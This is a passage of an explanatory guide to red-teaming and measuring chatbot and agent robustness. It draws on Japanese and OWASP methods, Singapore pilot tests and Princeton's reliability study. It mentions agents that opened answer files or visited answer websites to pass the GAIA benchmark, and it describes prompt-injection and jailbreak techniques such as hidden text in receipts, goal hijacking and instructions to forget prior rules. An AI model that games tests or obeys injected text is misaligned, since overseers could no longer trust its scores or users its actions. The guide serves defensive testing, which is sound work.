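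The OWASP manual approaches the same task differently. In its reconnaissance phase, according to NeuralTrust, testers gather information from the outside, for example by inferring a chatbot's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. Testers with a full diagram need this less, but they still learn how much an outsider could find out. In surface mapping, the next step, testers chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system, which is close to the Japanese diagram.

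### Choosing scenarios

In the Japanese method, a risk scenario describes what could go wrong and the damage it would do. The attack planner outlines the possible types of attack. Data scientists and security staff judge whether each could work and how it would affect the system. Managers, subject experts and the risk department estimate the harm to the business and its users.

The Japan AI Safety Institute gives seven sample scenarios for a chatbot that answers employees' questions from internal documents:

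- A hostile prompt makes the chatbot reveal confidential information.
- Someone plants false data in the document store.
- An attacker overloads the system until it stops.
- Fraudulent input produces discriminatory or false answers.
- Mismatched access rights let employees see documents they are not allowed to read.
- An administrator uploads a document that users should not see.
- Garbled or mistaken input makes the output unstable.

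The last two need no attacker. The shoe shop should include similar accidents, such as an employee uploading next month's sale terms too early.

The team then rates each scenario for feasibility and impact. An attack is highly feasible if it needs no special knowledge and works with common tools or known techniques. A complete shutdown or a direct leak of confidential information counts as high impact. The sample method adds the two scores.

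| | Feasibility high (3) | Feasibility medium (2) | Feasibility low (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact high (3)** | High (6) | High (5) | Medium (4) |
| **Impact medium (2)** | High (5) | Medium (4) | Medium (3) |
| **Impact low (1)** | Medium (4) | Medium (3) | Low (2) |

A scenario rated high requires action in the current system, while one rated medium can wait until the system is next replaced. That is a long time if the impact is high. A difficult attack can also suddenly become easy if somebody publishes a working method, which would raise its score from 4 to 6 without any change to the system. The institute presents the calculation only as an example, and the shop would do better to set a deadline for every high-impact scenario, however difficult the attack looks. The shop would also have to add financial loss to the criteria, which mostly cover outages and leaks.

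The sample spreadsheet lists the scenario about mismatched access rights as postponed. The reviewers apparently rated it less feasible because the environment did not manage access rights. That is reasonable while every employee may read every document, but the team would have to reconsider as soon as the company restricted access to any of them.

For each remaining risk, the team writes attack scenarios to assess whether hostile input can reach the model, whether it can make the model produce harmful output, and whether that output can get past later checks and do damage. For example, if a doctored receipt leads the chatbot to approve a refund but the payment tool rejects it, the model has failed but the system has prevented a loss. Even if the team decides that an attack would be unethical or illegal to carry out, the institute wants the scenario included in the report if it is high-risk.

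### Manual and automated probing

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends trying individual prompts before attacking the whole system. An automated tool can run a large library of known attacks and show which types have some effect. The testers then adapt those attacks to the system's documents, filters and tools, and check whether they cause real harm.

Automated tools are fast and repeatable, but they can only try the attacks in their library, and they produce many false positives. For example, a tool might count an attack as successful because the reply begins "Certainly", even though the reply then declines the refund. An expert therefore has to check every reported success by hand. Experts can also run attacks themselves and change their approach after each reply, as a real attacker would, but the results then depend heavily on their skill.

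AI agents can do some of this adaptive work. A tester gives the agent a goal and a strategy, and it writes its own attacks, some of which an expert might not have thought of. The institute notes that the agent needs careful tuning, and recommends combining all three methods. The shoe shop could use a tool for the known attacks, an agent for variations on the promising ones, and a person for anything involving the payment system.

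### Reproducing a finding

Because a chatbot's replies vary between runs, the Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to define clearly what counts as a successful attack, decide how many times to repeat each attack and log the conditions. For the refund chatbot, an attack should count as successful if the dummy payment system records a refund that the policy forbids. Merely promising such a refund in the chat is a separate and less serious failure.

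Repeated attempts are also needed after a repair, and the re-test should usually be larger than the test that found the fault. Suppose an attack succeeds in three of 20 attempts, or 15%. If the true rate is 15% and the repair did nothing, ten new attempts would still all fail about 20% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that the repair worked. Twenty would all fail only about 4% of the time. But three successes in 20 are also compatible with a true rate of only about 3%. At that rate, 20 attempts would all fail more than half the time even without a repair, and the team would need about 100 to bring that chance below 5%.

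### Reporting, repair and re-test

The Japan AI Safety Institute's samples include three documents that a red-teaming exercise produces. A spreadsheet lists the risk scenarios, the attack scenarios and the results. The red team's report describes each successful attack, with the inputs and replies, the reason for counting it as a success and possible remedies. The sample final report adds the likely damage to the business and the general approach to repairs. It also contains a four-month schedule for the 15 steps, a system diagram and a list of the information to protect, namely company know-how and personal data.

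All three documents could help an attacker, so the shop should restrict access to them. Testers also keep logs and screenshots, partly so that someone can repeat the attack after the repair.

The Japanese guide advises making repairs in stages. The shop might switch off automatic refunds the day the flaw is found, require staff approval for the next few weeks, and then rebuild the payment tool so that it checks every refund against the order record. The last repair is the most reliable because it works even if an attack on the model succeeds. A better input filter would also help, but the institute warns that filters cannot reliably stop every attack.

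After management approves the improvement plan, the red team disbands. Follow-up can mean checking settings, reviewing documents or, "if necessary", attacking again. The first two are not enough for a serious finding, because they show that someone made the change but not that it works. At least one tester should stay available, or the engineers who made the repair may end up judging their own work.

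The OWASP manual links repairs more closely to later testing. NeuralTrust says the team pairs every confirmed attack with a way to detect it once the system is in use, and adds successful attacks to the automatic tests that run whenever developers change the software. The shop would then find out quickly if a new model version brought back an old fault. The tests should include variations on the original attack.

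### A finding record for the refund chatbot

Together, the Japanese steps and NeuralTrust's account of the OWASP phases suggest the fields for recording a finding, though neither prescribes a single form. The shoe shop's record might look like this (all details are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden text in an uploaded receipt leads to a cash refund on sale shoes |
| Version | Chatbot release 2.3; supplier's model, March version; system prompt 14; policy pages of 1 April |
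| Conditions | Test copy with a dummy payment system; ordinary customer account; all filters and alerts on |
| Expected result | Store credit only |
| Definition of success | The payment record shows a cash refund |
| Number of attempts | 20, each with a clean copy of the order database |
| Outcome | Three cash refunds; in two other runs the chatbot promised a refund but issued none |
| Detection | No alert |
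| Severity | High (5): feasibility 3, because the technique is known and needs only common tools; impact 2, because a cap limits each refund |
| Cause | The payment tool accepts the model's decision without checking whether the shoes were in a sale |
| Evidence | Log and screenshots in the restricted folder |
| Owner and deadline | Head of payments engineering; 14 days |
| Repair | Automatic refunds off the same day; payment tool now rejects cash refunds on sale items |
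| Re-test result | Release 2.4: no refunds in 100 attempts with the original file, or in 100 with new variations; the chatbot still promised one in six of the 200 |
| Status | Payment fault closed by the tester; false promises open as a separate finding |

The re-test entry shows why the recorded outcome needs more detail than "passed" or "failed". The shop no longer loses money, but hidden text can still influence the model. If the shop later gives the chatbot another tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses, the same weakness could cause other damage. The false promises are themselves a problem, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misdescribed a refund policy.

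The version field is just as important, because the 200 clean attempts would be weak evidence about a new model from the supplier. The rejection rule in the payment tool does not depend on the model, so it would probably still work, but the team should run the tests again.

### What the findings say about frequency

A common criticism of red teaming is that it finds failures without showing how often they occur. Testers choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble and revise the ones that don't, so their attempts are not a random sample of what customers type. The number of findings also depends on the testers' time and skill. If one team finds 12 faults in its chatbot in three weeks and another team finds four in a different chatbot in three days, the first chatbot is not necessarily worse.

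The Japan AI Safety Institute accepts much of this. Its guide says that a red team has limited time and resources, so real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails. It therefore recommends concentrating on the most serious risks and repeating the exercise after release. This makes better use of the testers' time but still produces no estimate of frequency.

The OWASP manual puts more weight on measurement. NeuralTrust lists metrics including the attack success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Both measure how the system responds to a particular set of attacks. The finding record gives an attack success rate of 15% before the repair. Like the results for the hostile prompts in Litmus, this figure doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use.

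A low rate can also make a system look safer than it is, because attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has a 15% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Two dishonest customers who each tried once a month would obtain an average of 0.3 improper refunds a month. If each tried 20 times a month, they would obtain an average of six, unless the shop blocked them after the first. Estimating losses therefore requires knowing how many attackers there are and how persistent they are, neither of which a red team can measure.

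Benchmarks and monitoring can fill part of the gap. IMDA suggests using red teaming to probe the weaknesses that benchmarks reveal, and red-team findings can also be used to build benchmarks. Once the testers have found the fault with receipts, the shop can assemble a fixed set of several hundred doctored and ordinary receipts and use it to compare each new version. To estimate how often the fault occurs in practice, the shop would have to check a random sample of real refunds against the order records.

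## Three chatbots under attack: measuring resistance to hostile prompts

A red team can prove that an attack works, but to learn whether a new chatbot resists attacks better than the old one, a company has to count attempts and successes consistently. Three exercises in Singapore's assurance pilot tried this on public-facing chatbots. The published accounts describe the methods in detail but give no failure rates.

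### How the testers built their attacks

IMDA divides a hostile prompt into a goal and a technique. The goal is the harmful result the attacker wants, such as the disclosure of a customer's credit card number. The technique is the wording meant to get past the safeguards, such as an order to forget all previous instructions or a claim to be the branch manager. A tester can therefore produce many attacks by combining a list of goals with a list of techniques.

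The testing company AIDX did this with Assure.ai, a customer service chatbot from the systems integrator Fourtitude. Fourtitude was worried that a language model developed overseas would not know South-East Asian laws and customs on race and religion. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), it gave AIDX 68 seed questions on 34 topics, of which 11 were racial, ten religious, nine cultural and four about general safety. AIDX put the questions to the chatbot as they were, then applied ten techniques to each, which made 680 hostile prompts. One technique, goal hijacking, tries to replace the chatbot's task with the attacker's. Another, deep inception, buries the request in layers of fiction. (IMDA describes AIDX as writing 680 prompts and then applying the ten techniques to them, but the 680 already include the techniques.)

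Changi Airport's assistant, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. Prism Eval, a Paris company, attacked it with an automated tool that revises its prompts based on the replies. If AskMax refused to explain how to smuggle goods through customs, for example, the tool might ask again on behalf of a novelist, then build on whichever version got the fullest answer. The tool used about 27,000 prompts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). They covered six of its 17 categories of behaviour: misinformation, social engineering, hate, illegal activities, exploitation and violence.

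The third chatbot, CheckMate, is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service to which people forward suspicious messages, images and links. An AI agent searches the web, visits pages or scans the links, and the user receives a short verdict. A scammer might therefore alter a message so that the agent declares it genuine. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how Advai, a British testing company, tested the service in three stages. Advai began with 450 ready-made prompts: 300 from PINT, a benchmark of prompt injections, 100 from BIPIA, which hides instructions in material such as web pages, and 50 of Advai's own. Experts then wrote 386 prompts aimed at making the service produce harmful content, stop responding or give a false verdict. Finally, language models wrote 380 prompts based on the experts' prompts, to indicate how often the failures the experts had found would occur.

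| | Fourtitude | Changi Airport | CheckMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | AIDX | Prism Eval | Advai |
| Attacks | 680 fixed prompts | About 27,000 prompts, revised as the test went on | 450 ready-made, 386 by people, 380 by language models |
| Main measure | Attack success rate | Average number of steps to a harmful reply | Whether an attack caused one of three failures |
| Published result | Safer than the underlying model | None on how well it resisted | Resilient to a variety of attacks |
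| Not published | The actual scores | Steps needed; failures in each category | Failure rates |

AIDX ran the same prompts on the language model underneath Assure.ai and concluded that the chatbot's safeguards had made it safer. The only chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results, so it doesn't show how much safer. The underlying model also lacked Fourtitude's instructions to stick to bills and opening hours, so a chatbot could easily beat it just by declining everything off its subject.

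Advai attributed CheckMate's resilience more to the service's design than to the choice of language model. CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately, restricts both, and handles each message as a single exchange, so an attacker can't gradually weaken its resistance over a long conversation. A scam also has to get past the agent and fool the person who forwarded it. The explanation is plausible, but Advai tested the service as a whole, so it could not determine how much each feature contributed.

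### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the tester was seeking. If 34 of AIDX's 680 prompts had worked, the rate would have been 5%. The rate depends on what the tester counts as a success.

Prism Eval's LLM judge scored AskMax's replies from −2, a complete refusal, to +4, detailed harmful information. An attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 3 or more. If 20 of 1,000 replies scored 3 or 4 and another 80 scored 2, the attack success rate would be 2%, but it would rise to 10% if a score of 2 also counted. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judgements of harm make red-teaming results harder to interpret and compare.

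In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, because the comparisons are "apples-to-oranges" or the measurements have low validity. The three pilot exercises did not publish their rates, but those rates would not have been comparable, because the exercises differed in their goals, techniques, numbers of attempts and definitions of success. A rate of 5% for one chatbot and 10% for another would not show which was safer. Even the results within one exercise may not be comparable. Prism Eval upgraded its platform during the Changi test, and the testers had to attack the remaining categories through the new version, so a higher success rate in those categories might have come from a better tool.

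The choice of replies for human review can also distort the rate. AIDX's experts reviewed only high-risk replies with low safety scores. They could clear a harmless reply that the automated scorer had marked as unsafe, but they would not see a harmful one that it had passed, such as an insult to a religious group in a local idiom. Fourtitude was worried about such replies. The experts should also have read a random sample of the replies that scored well.

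A graded measure records partial successes. IMDA describes one called attack success value, which measures how closely the output matches the attacker's objective. For example, if an application is supposed to judge whether a product review is positive, and planted text tells it to sort spam instead, the attack success value is the application's accuracy at sorting spam.

Averaging graded scores can hide the worst reply. On Prism Eval's scale, a chatbot that refuses nine requests outright and answers the tenth in full harmful detail averages −1.4. Another that gives ten evasive replies, each scoring −1, averages −1 and so looks less safe, even though it gave no dangerous information. A team that uses a graded scale should also report how many replies received the maximum score.

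### Steps to failure, and damage to the proper task

Prism Eval reported the average number of steps its tool needed to get a harmful reply. This indicates how much effort an attack takes, but the average can mislead if it leaves out attacks that never succeed. Suppose a tester pursues ten goals, with a limit of 50 steps for each. One chatbot produces a harmful reply for two of the goals, both at step 5, and resists the other eight. A second produces one for all ten, each at step 15. The averages for successful attacks are 5 and 15 steps, so the second chatbot appears three times as resistant, even though every attack on it succeeded.

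AI Verify Foundation does not explain how Prism Eval treated attacks that never succeeded. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the step limit and the share of goals that no attack achieved within it. The chatbot's earliest failure is worth reporting too, since a casual user may try only two or three times.

Attacks can do damage without achieving their goal. IMDA therefore recommends measuring how well an application performs its proper task with and without an attack. For example, a tester could send 200 scam messages to a service like CheckMate, then send them again with hidden instructions for the agent to call them genuine.

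| Result | Ordinary scam messages | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a scam | 180 | 150 |
| Wrongly called genuine | 0 | 10 |
| No verdict | 20 | 40 |

The attack success rate is 5%, because ten messages got the verdict the scammer wanted. But the share of correct verdicts fell from 90% to 75%, mainly because 20 more users got no answer. The 75% figure would also be misleading on its own, since the service already failed on 10% of messages before the attack.

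### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 4,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The last column is the average number of prompts per category in the Changi test. A tester who tries that many will almost certainly find a prompt that works, so saying a chatbot "was broken" means little without the number of attempts. Withstanding 20 attempts is also weak evidence that a chatbot is resistant.

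Real attempts are not independent, partly because prompts differ, so the true chance of at least one success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, an attacker who sends the same randomly chosen prompt 20 times still has a 5% chance. If half the prompts work one time in ten and the other half never do, the average rate per attempt is again 5%, but the chance over 20 repeats of one randomly chosen prompt is about 44%.

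Attackers also learn from refusals. They may be able to tell which word triggered one and leave it out of the next attempt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. But a company can block an account after several obvious attacks, which stops the sequence early.

In Fourtitude's test set, the same overall success rate can reflect very different weaknesses. Suppose again that 34 of the 680 prompts worked, a rate of 5%. If each success came from a different seed question, an attacker who tried all ten techniques would get an unsafe answer to half of the 68 questions. If the successes were concentrated in as few questions as possible, only four questions, or 6%, would be affected. All 34 could also come from one technique, and an attacker who knew it would succeed on half of the questions without trying the other nine. Only a breakdown by question and technique can distinguish these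 cases.

CheckMate raises a similar problem. Advai ran its 380 generated prompts as 1,112 queries because it repeated some of them. A prompt that works once in three runs counts as one success out of three in a per-query rate but one out of one in a per-prompt rate, so evaluators have to state which rate they are reporting.

### When the chatbot refuses everyone

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. AIDX therefore had trouble deciding what counted as a "successful defence", because some refusals were legitimate and others would have made the chatbot less useful. If Assure.ai avoided every mention of religion, for example, it might refuse to answer an ordinary question about whether an office is open during a religious festival. If AIDX's prompts all concern sensitive subjects, such a chatbot scores better the more it refuses.

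At Changi Airport, a second tester, Guardrails AI, looked for this fault. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's documents, and automated judges checked them for invented facts, toxic language and excessive refusal. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment to match the airport's criteria. People then checked a sample of the verdicts from every topic.

A tester can measure wrongful refusals as a share of all refusals or as a share of ordinary questions. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 ordinary questions and 100 hostile prompts, and refuses 30 of the questions and 70 of the prompts. Wrongful refusals are then 30% of all refusals, but only 3% of ordinary questions. If the tester doubles the number of hostile prompts and the chatbot refuses the same share of them, the first figure falls to about 18%. The second stays at 3% because the chatbot's handling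 of ordinary questions hasn't changed, so it is the better measure for comparing tests.

Testers can take harmless questions from public benchmarks such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 that a model should refuse. IMDA lists a question about how to make one's wife "explode with laughter" as an example of the unsafe prompts, apparently by mistake, since it is clearly meant to be safe. An airport assistant could reasonably decline that question as off-topic, so its testers need harmless questions that sound alarming but are about air travel, such as where to check in a hunting rifle or whether a passenger can carry a lighter.

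The problem is harder for CheckMate because its users forward manipulative messages to have them checked. A filter that blocked every message containing suspicious instructions would protect the agent, but it would also block messages the agent is meant to check.

### Testing an input filter by itself

Prism Eval and Advai judged only the responses of the complete application, so their exercises could not show whether an input filter or the language model had stopped an attack. To find out, a team can send the filter messages that people have labelled as hostile or harmless and record which ones it blocks.

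PINT was made for this purpose and includes harmless messages that look like attacks. Advai used only the injections, so this part of its test couldn't show whether harmless messages were wrongly blocked.

Suppose an airport tests its filter with 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless questions.

| Message | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks | 180 correct blocks | 20 missed attacks |
| 1,000 harmless questions | 30 mistaken blocks | 970 correctly let through |

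The filter catches 90% of the attacks and blocks only 3% of the harmless questions, but when attacks are rare, most of the messages it blocks are harmless. If 100 of the airport's 100,000 monthly messages are attacks, the filter stops 90 of them and also blocks about 3,000 harmless messages from travellers, which make up roughly 97% of everything it blocks.

Many filters score each message and block those above a cut-off. The result in the table might come from a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The airport can move the cut-off, with effects such as these (the figures are again invented).

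| Cut-off | Attacks missed each month | Ordinary travellers blocked each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 of 100 | About 500 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | About 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 100 | About 12,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 would stop seven more attacks and block about 9,000 more travellers. That is not worthwhile for an assistant that only gives directions to the gate, since the worst likely result of an attack is an embarrassing screenshot. It might be worthwhile for a chatbot that can change bookings, but limiting what the chatbot can change would probably protect travellers better and inconvenience fewer of them.

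IMDA advises teams to collect the messages that the filter misclassified and look up their scores, because changing the cut-off fixes only some errors. If the cut-off is 0.5 and an attack scored 0.45, lowering the cut-off slightly would catch it. If the filter gave an attack a score of only 0.02, the team needs a second filter or a new detection rule for that kind of attack. After any change, the team should test the filter again with new messages.

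The team should also test the filter in every language its customers use. In another of the pilot's exercises, the testing platform Vulcan found that a manufacturer's safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese. Fourtitude wants its chatbot to handle Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and several dialects, sometimes mixed in one sentence, so testing the filter only in English would show little about how well it works for many customers.

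An attack that a filter misses can still fail, because the language model may refuse the request or an output filter may catch the reply. Attacks also get past a filter that did well in its own test when the attacker plants the instructions in a document the filter never reads. The team therefore has to test the complete application again after it adjusts the filter.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

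A fixed set of attacks is useful because a team can run it again. If Fourtitude ran the same 680 prompts on its next release and the success rate rose from 5% to 8%, it would have good reason to look for a new fault. The set is also quick to run, and AIDX finished its first round of tests in a day. But AIDX's rules required it to delete all test data and results at the end of the project, so Fourtitude can't make that comparison unless it kept a copy.

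Reuse is also the main weakness, because engineers who know the prompts may add rules that recognise their wording, which raises the score more than the chatbot's real resistance. Ready-made sets may also not suit the application. Advai found that public benchmarks gave a useful first impression of CheckMate but did not strongly indicate its overall robustness, partly because the service's own instructions and review steps change how it behaves. The attacks that experts wrote for CheckMate were more relevant but took much more work. Advai spent 115 hours on human evaluation, compared with 16 hours on building the system that generated prompts automatically.

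An adaptive test is closer to what a determined attacker does, but it is harder to repeat. Prism Eval's tool would send different prompts to the next version of AskMax, because that version would give different replies. The judge's mistakes also matter more, because the tool may revise its prompts in ways that draw out replies the judge misreads.

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defences that had done well on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Passing a fixed test therefore shows only that a chatbot resisted those particular prompts. Such tests help catch old faults that return, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot can resist an attacker who sees its replies and tries something else.

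Passing a test against an adaptive attacker is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how capable the attacker was. AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that the tool Prism Eval used was designed largely for testing language models, and that tests of complete chatbots would benefit from techniques specific to the application. Someone who knew how AskMax's input filter worked could write prompts to get around it. AI Verify Foundation also warns that publishing too much about an application's internal design makes it easier to attack. A company can withhold these details from the public but share them with its testers, since an attacker may eventually work them out.

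The company can then replace "passed" with a statement that a buyer can assess. For an airport assistant, it might report that two testers who knew how the filter worked achieved three of 30 harmful goals, with 200 attempts at each goal and the chance to revise their prompts after every reply. It might also report that the assistant refused 2% of ordinary questions. A buyer could still object that a real attacker would have more time, but would know how much time the testers had.

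## Princeton's study of agent reliability: robustness and repeated runs

An agent can fail even when nobody is attacking it. It might grant a refund when a customer asks in full sentences but not when another asks for the same refund in slang, or it might complete a request on Monday and fail at the same request on Tuesday. An average success rate doesn't show either problem.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton University researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these problems in agents built on 15 language models. They found that the agents' success rates had risen much faster than their reliability.

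### What the study measures

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing have long treated reliability as more than average performance. Rabanser and colleagues drew on those fields to divide it into four parts:

- Consistency across repeated runs of the same task.
- Robustness to changes in the wording, the data format or the tools.
- Predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
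- Safety, which in the study's narrow sense is how rarely the agent breaks its rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The study covers accidental variation and leaves out hostile inputs. Its overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

They calculate consistency and robustness as follows. In the first formula, *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task.

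| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks |
| Consistency of the mix of actions | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of runs |
| Consistency of the order of actions | 1 − average of (edits that turn one run's list of actions into the other's ÷ length of the longer list) |
| Consistency of resources | *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>, where *v* is the average of (standard deviation ÷ mean) for cost, time and similar quantities |
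| Robustness to faults, to format changes or to rewording | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |

With five runs of a task, outcome consistency is 1 if all the runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. An agent that fails a task every time therefore also scores 1.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the shoe shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy, verifies the customer's identity and issues the refund. In another run, it verifies the identity first and does the rest in the same order. Both runs contain the same actions, so the consistency of the mix is 1. Moving the identity check takes two edits (a deletion and an insertion) in a list of four actions, so the consistency of the order is only 0.5. Both runs are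 acceptable, but a run that issued the refund before verifying the identity would not be, and these measures don't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable changes in order.

The study's preprint contained an error in the formula for outcome consistency. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the study's results, the old formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the runs disagreed, so it measured the share of tasks with unanimous results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 30% to 75% for this score in *New Paper*, their own article about the preprint. The tracker's 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 under the corrected formula, but the difference is not evidence of progress because the two formulas measure different things.

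The corrected formula still overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs often split four to one or even all have the same result, so its expected score is 0.2. With 20 runs, it would be 0.05. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

### The agents and their tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested each agent on tasks from two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which can require web searches, code and attached files. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and the scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Earlier research had found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. On the full set, agents looked more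 overconfident than they were because the scorer had marked some confident, correct work as wrong.

The agents attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers set the models' temperature to zero to reduce randomness in their choice of words. Results still varied because of factors such as rounding errors and changing loads on the suppliers' servers. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these ran on their default settings. Their consistency is therefore not strictly comparable with that of the other models.

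The researchers also audited their test software and found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website with the answers. Princeton University has since closed these routes. An agent that copies its answers looks accurate, consistent and robust to rewording, so a validation team should read some transcripts before trusting a high score on any of these measures.

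The newest model in the study is Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The study also includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### How far reliability rose with success

The 15 agents' success rates on the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. In a linear fit, reliability rises by about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of success. About three quarters of that rise comes from predictability. For the same ten points, consistency rises by about 0.01 and robustness by less.

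Even the rise in predictability partly reflects the rise in success. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability as 1 minus the average Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, its Brier score is 1 for every failure and 0 for every success, so its predictability equals its success rate. Such an agent becomes more "predictable" as it succeeds more often, although its confidence never helps anyone spot a failure. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a successful task got a higher confidence rating than a failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the tracker's agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. On GAIA, discrimination has hardly improved and has fallen in some of the newest models.

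Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of actions, but barely on GAIA. Princeton University reports that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

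A weak agent can score well on some of these measures. *Claude 3 Haiku*, Princeton University's tracker page on one of the oldest models, shows an agent that succeeds in only 20.5% of τ-bench runs but scores 0.76 for outcome consistency and 0.98 for robustness. The agent is consistent because it mostly fails the same tasks every time, and robust because its success rate is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much. A team should set a minimum success rate before it looks at these scores.

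Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because current agents are far from perfect. They accept the objection that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent and would not need it. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think success rates would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of the remaining failures stopped mattering.

The researchers also acknowledge that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The comparison with accuracy also depends on the scales used. Average robustness is already about 0.93, so it has little room to rise, however much agents improve.

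The two benchmarks cover a small sample of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) for each. A company can't use the tracker to determine how reliable its own agent is, but it can test the agent with the same methods.

### Building a robustness test

The shoe shop's team would start with tasks whose right outcome it knows, such as a full refund for unworn shoes returned after 20 days. It would then alter each task in ways that should leave the outcome the same. Five kinds of change are common, and each can accidentally change the right outcome.

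| Change | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Can I send these back?" instead of "I would like a refund" | The new text asks for the same thing and leaves out no detail |
| Misspelling | "refnud" | The error doesn't alter a size, a date or an order number |
| Reordered options | The agent sees store credit listed before cash | If the options have letters, the answer key follows the new order |
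| Changed tool format | The order tool returns "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00" | The new format contains the same information |
| A tool that fails | The payment tool times out once | The agent can still finish by trying again or using another tool |

The last check is easy to overlook. If the payment tool stays down, the agent can't issue the refund and should instead tell the customer so honestly and refer them to staff. That is worth testing, but the team has to score it as a different task.

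Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, they also instructed the simulated customer to keep up this style in later messages. Some examples in their paper show why a person should check the rewordings. One GAIA task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city. In an airline example, from a set with stronger changes than those in the main test, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags with me---three total", which may mean that some are cabin bags. The filter they describe removes formatting debris and rewordings of fewer than ten characters, so it would catch neither problem.

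A simple safeguard is to give the altered task to a colleague who hasn't seen the original and ask what the right outcome is. If the colleague gives a different answer or asks for missing information, the team should discard or correct the task.

To test format changes, the researchers renamed data fields, rewrote dates and times, and wrapped the tools' replies in an extra layer. To test faults, they set the software to inject errors such as timeouts, refused connections and incomplete data into 20% of tool calls. Most agents performed almost as well as usual in both tests. Rewording the tasks separated the agents more clearly, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 on the tracker. An agent that normally succeeds in 75% of tasks and scores 0.84 would succeed in 63% of the reworded ones.

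Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with changes in wording. The fault test may have been too easy. In the paper's code outline, the test software retries a disturbed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the software works this way, errors reach the agent in only about 2% of its calls (10.5% of the 20% that are disturbed). An agent that makes ten calls per task would then complete about four in five tasks without encountering a fault. A team that copies the test should count the faults that actually reach the agent.

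### The average drop and the share right in every version

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness by comparing average success rates, which can hide many changes in the results of individual tasks. Suppose the shoe shop's agent attempts five tasks, each in four versions.

| Task | Original | Reworded | Misspelt | New date format | Right in every version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days | Right | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
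| Credit for sale shoes | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| Exchange for a larger size | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Return after 40 days | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
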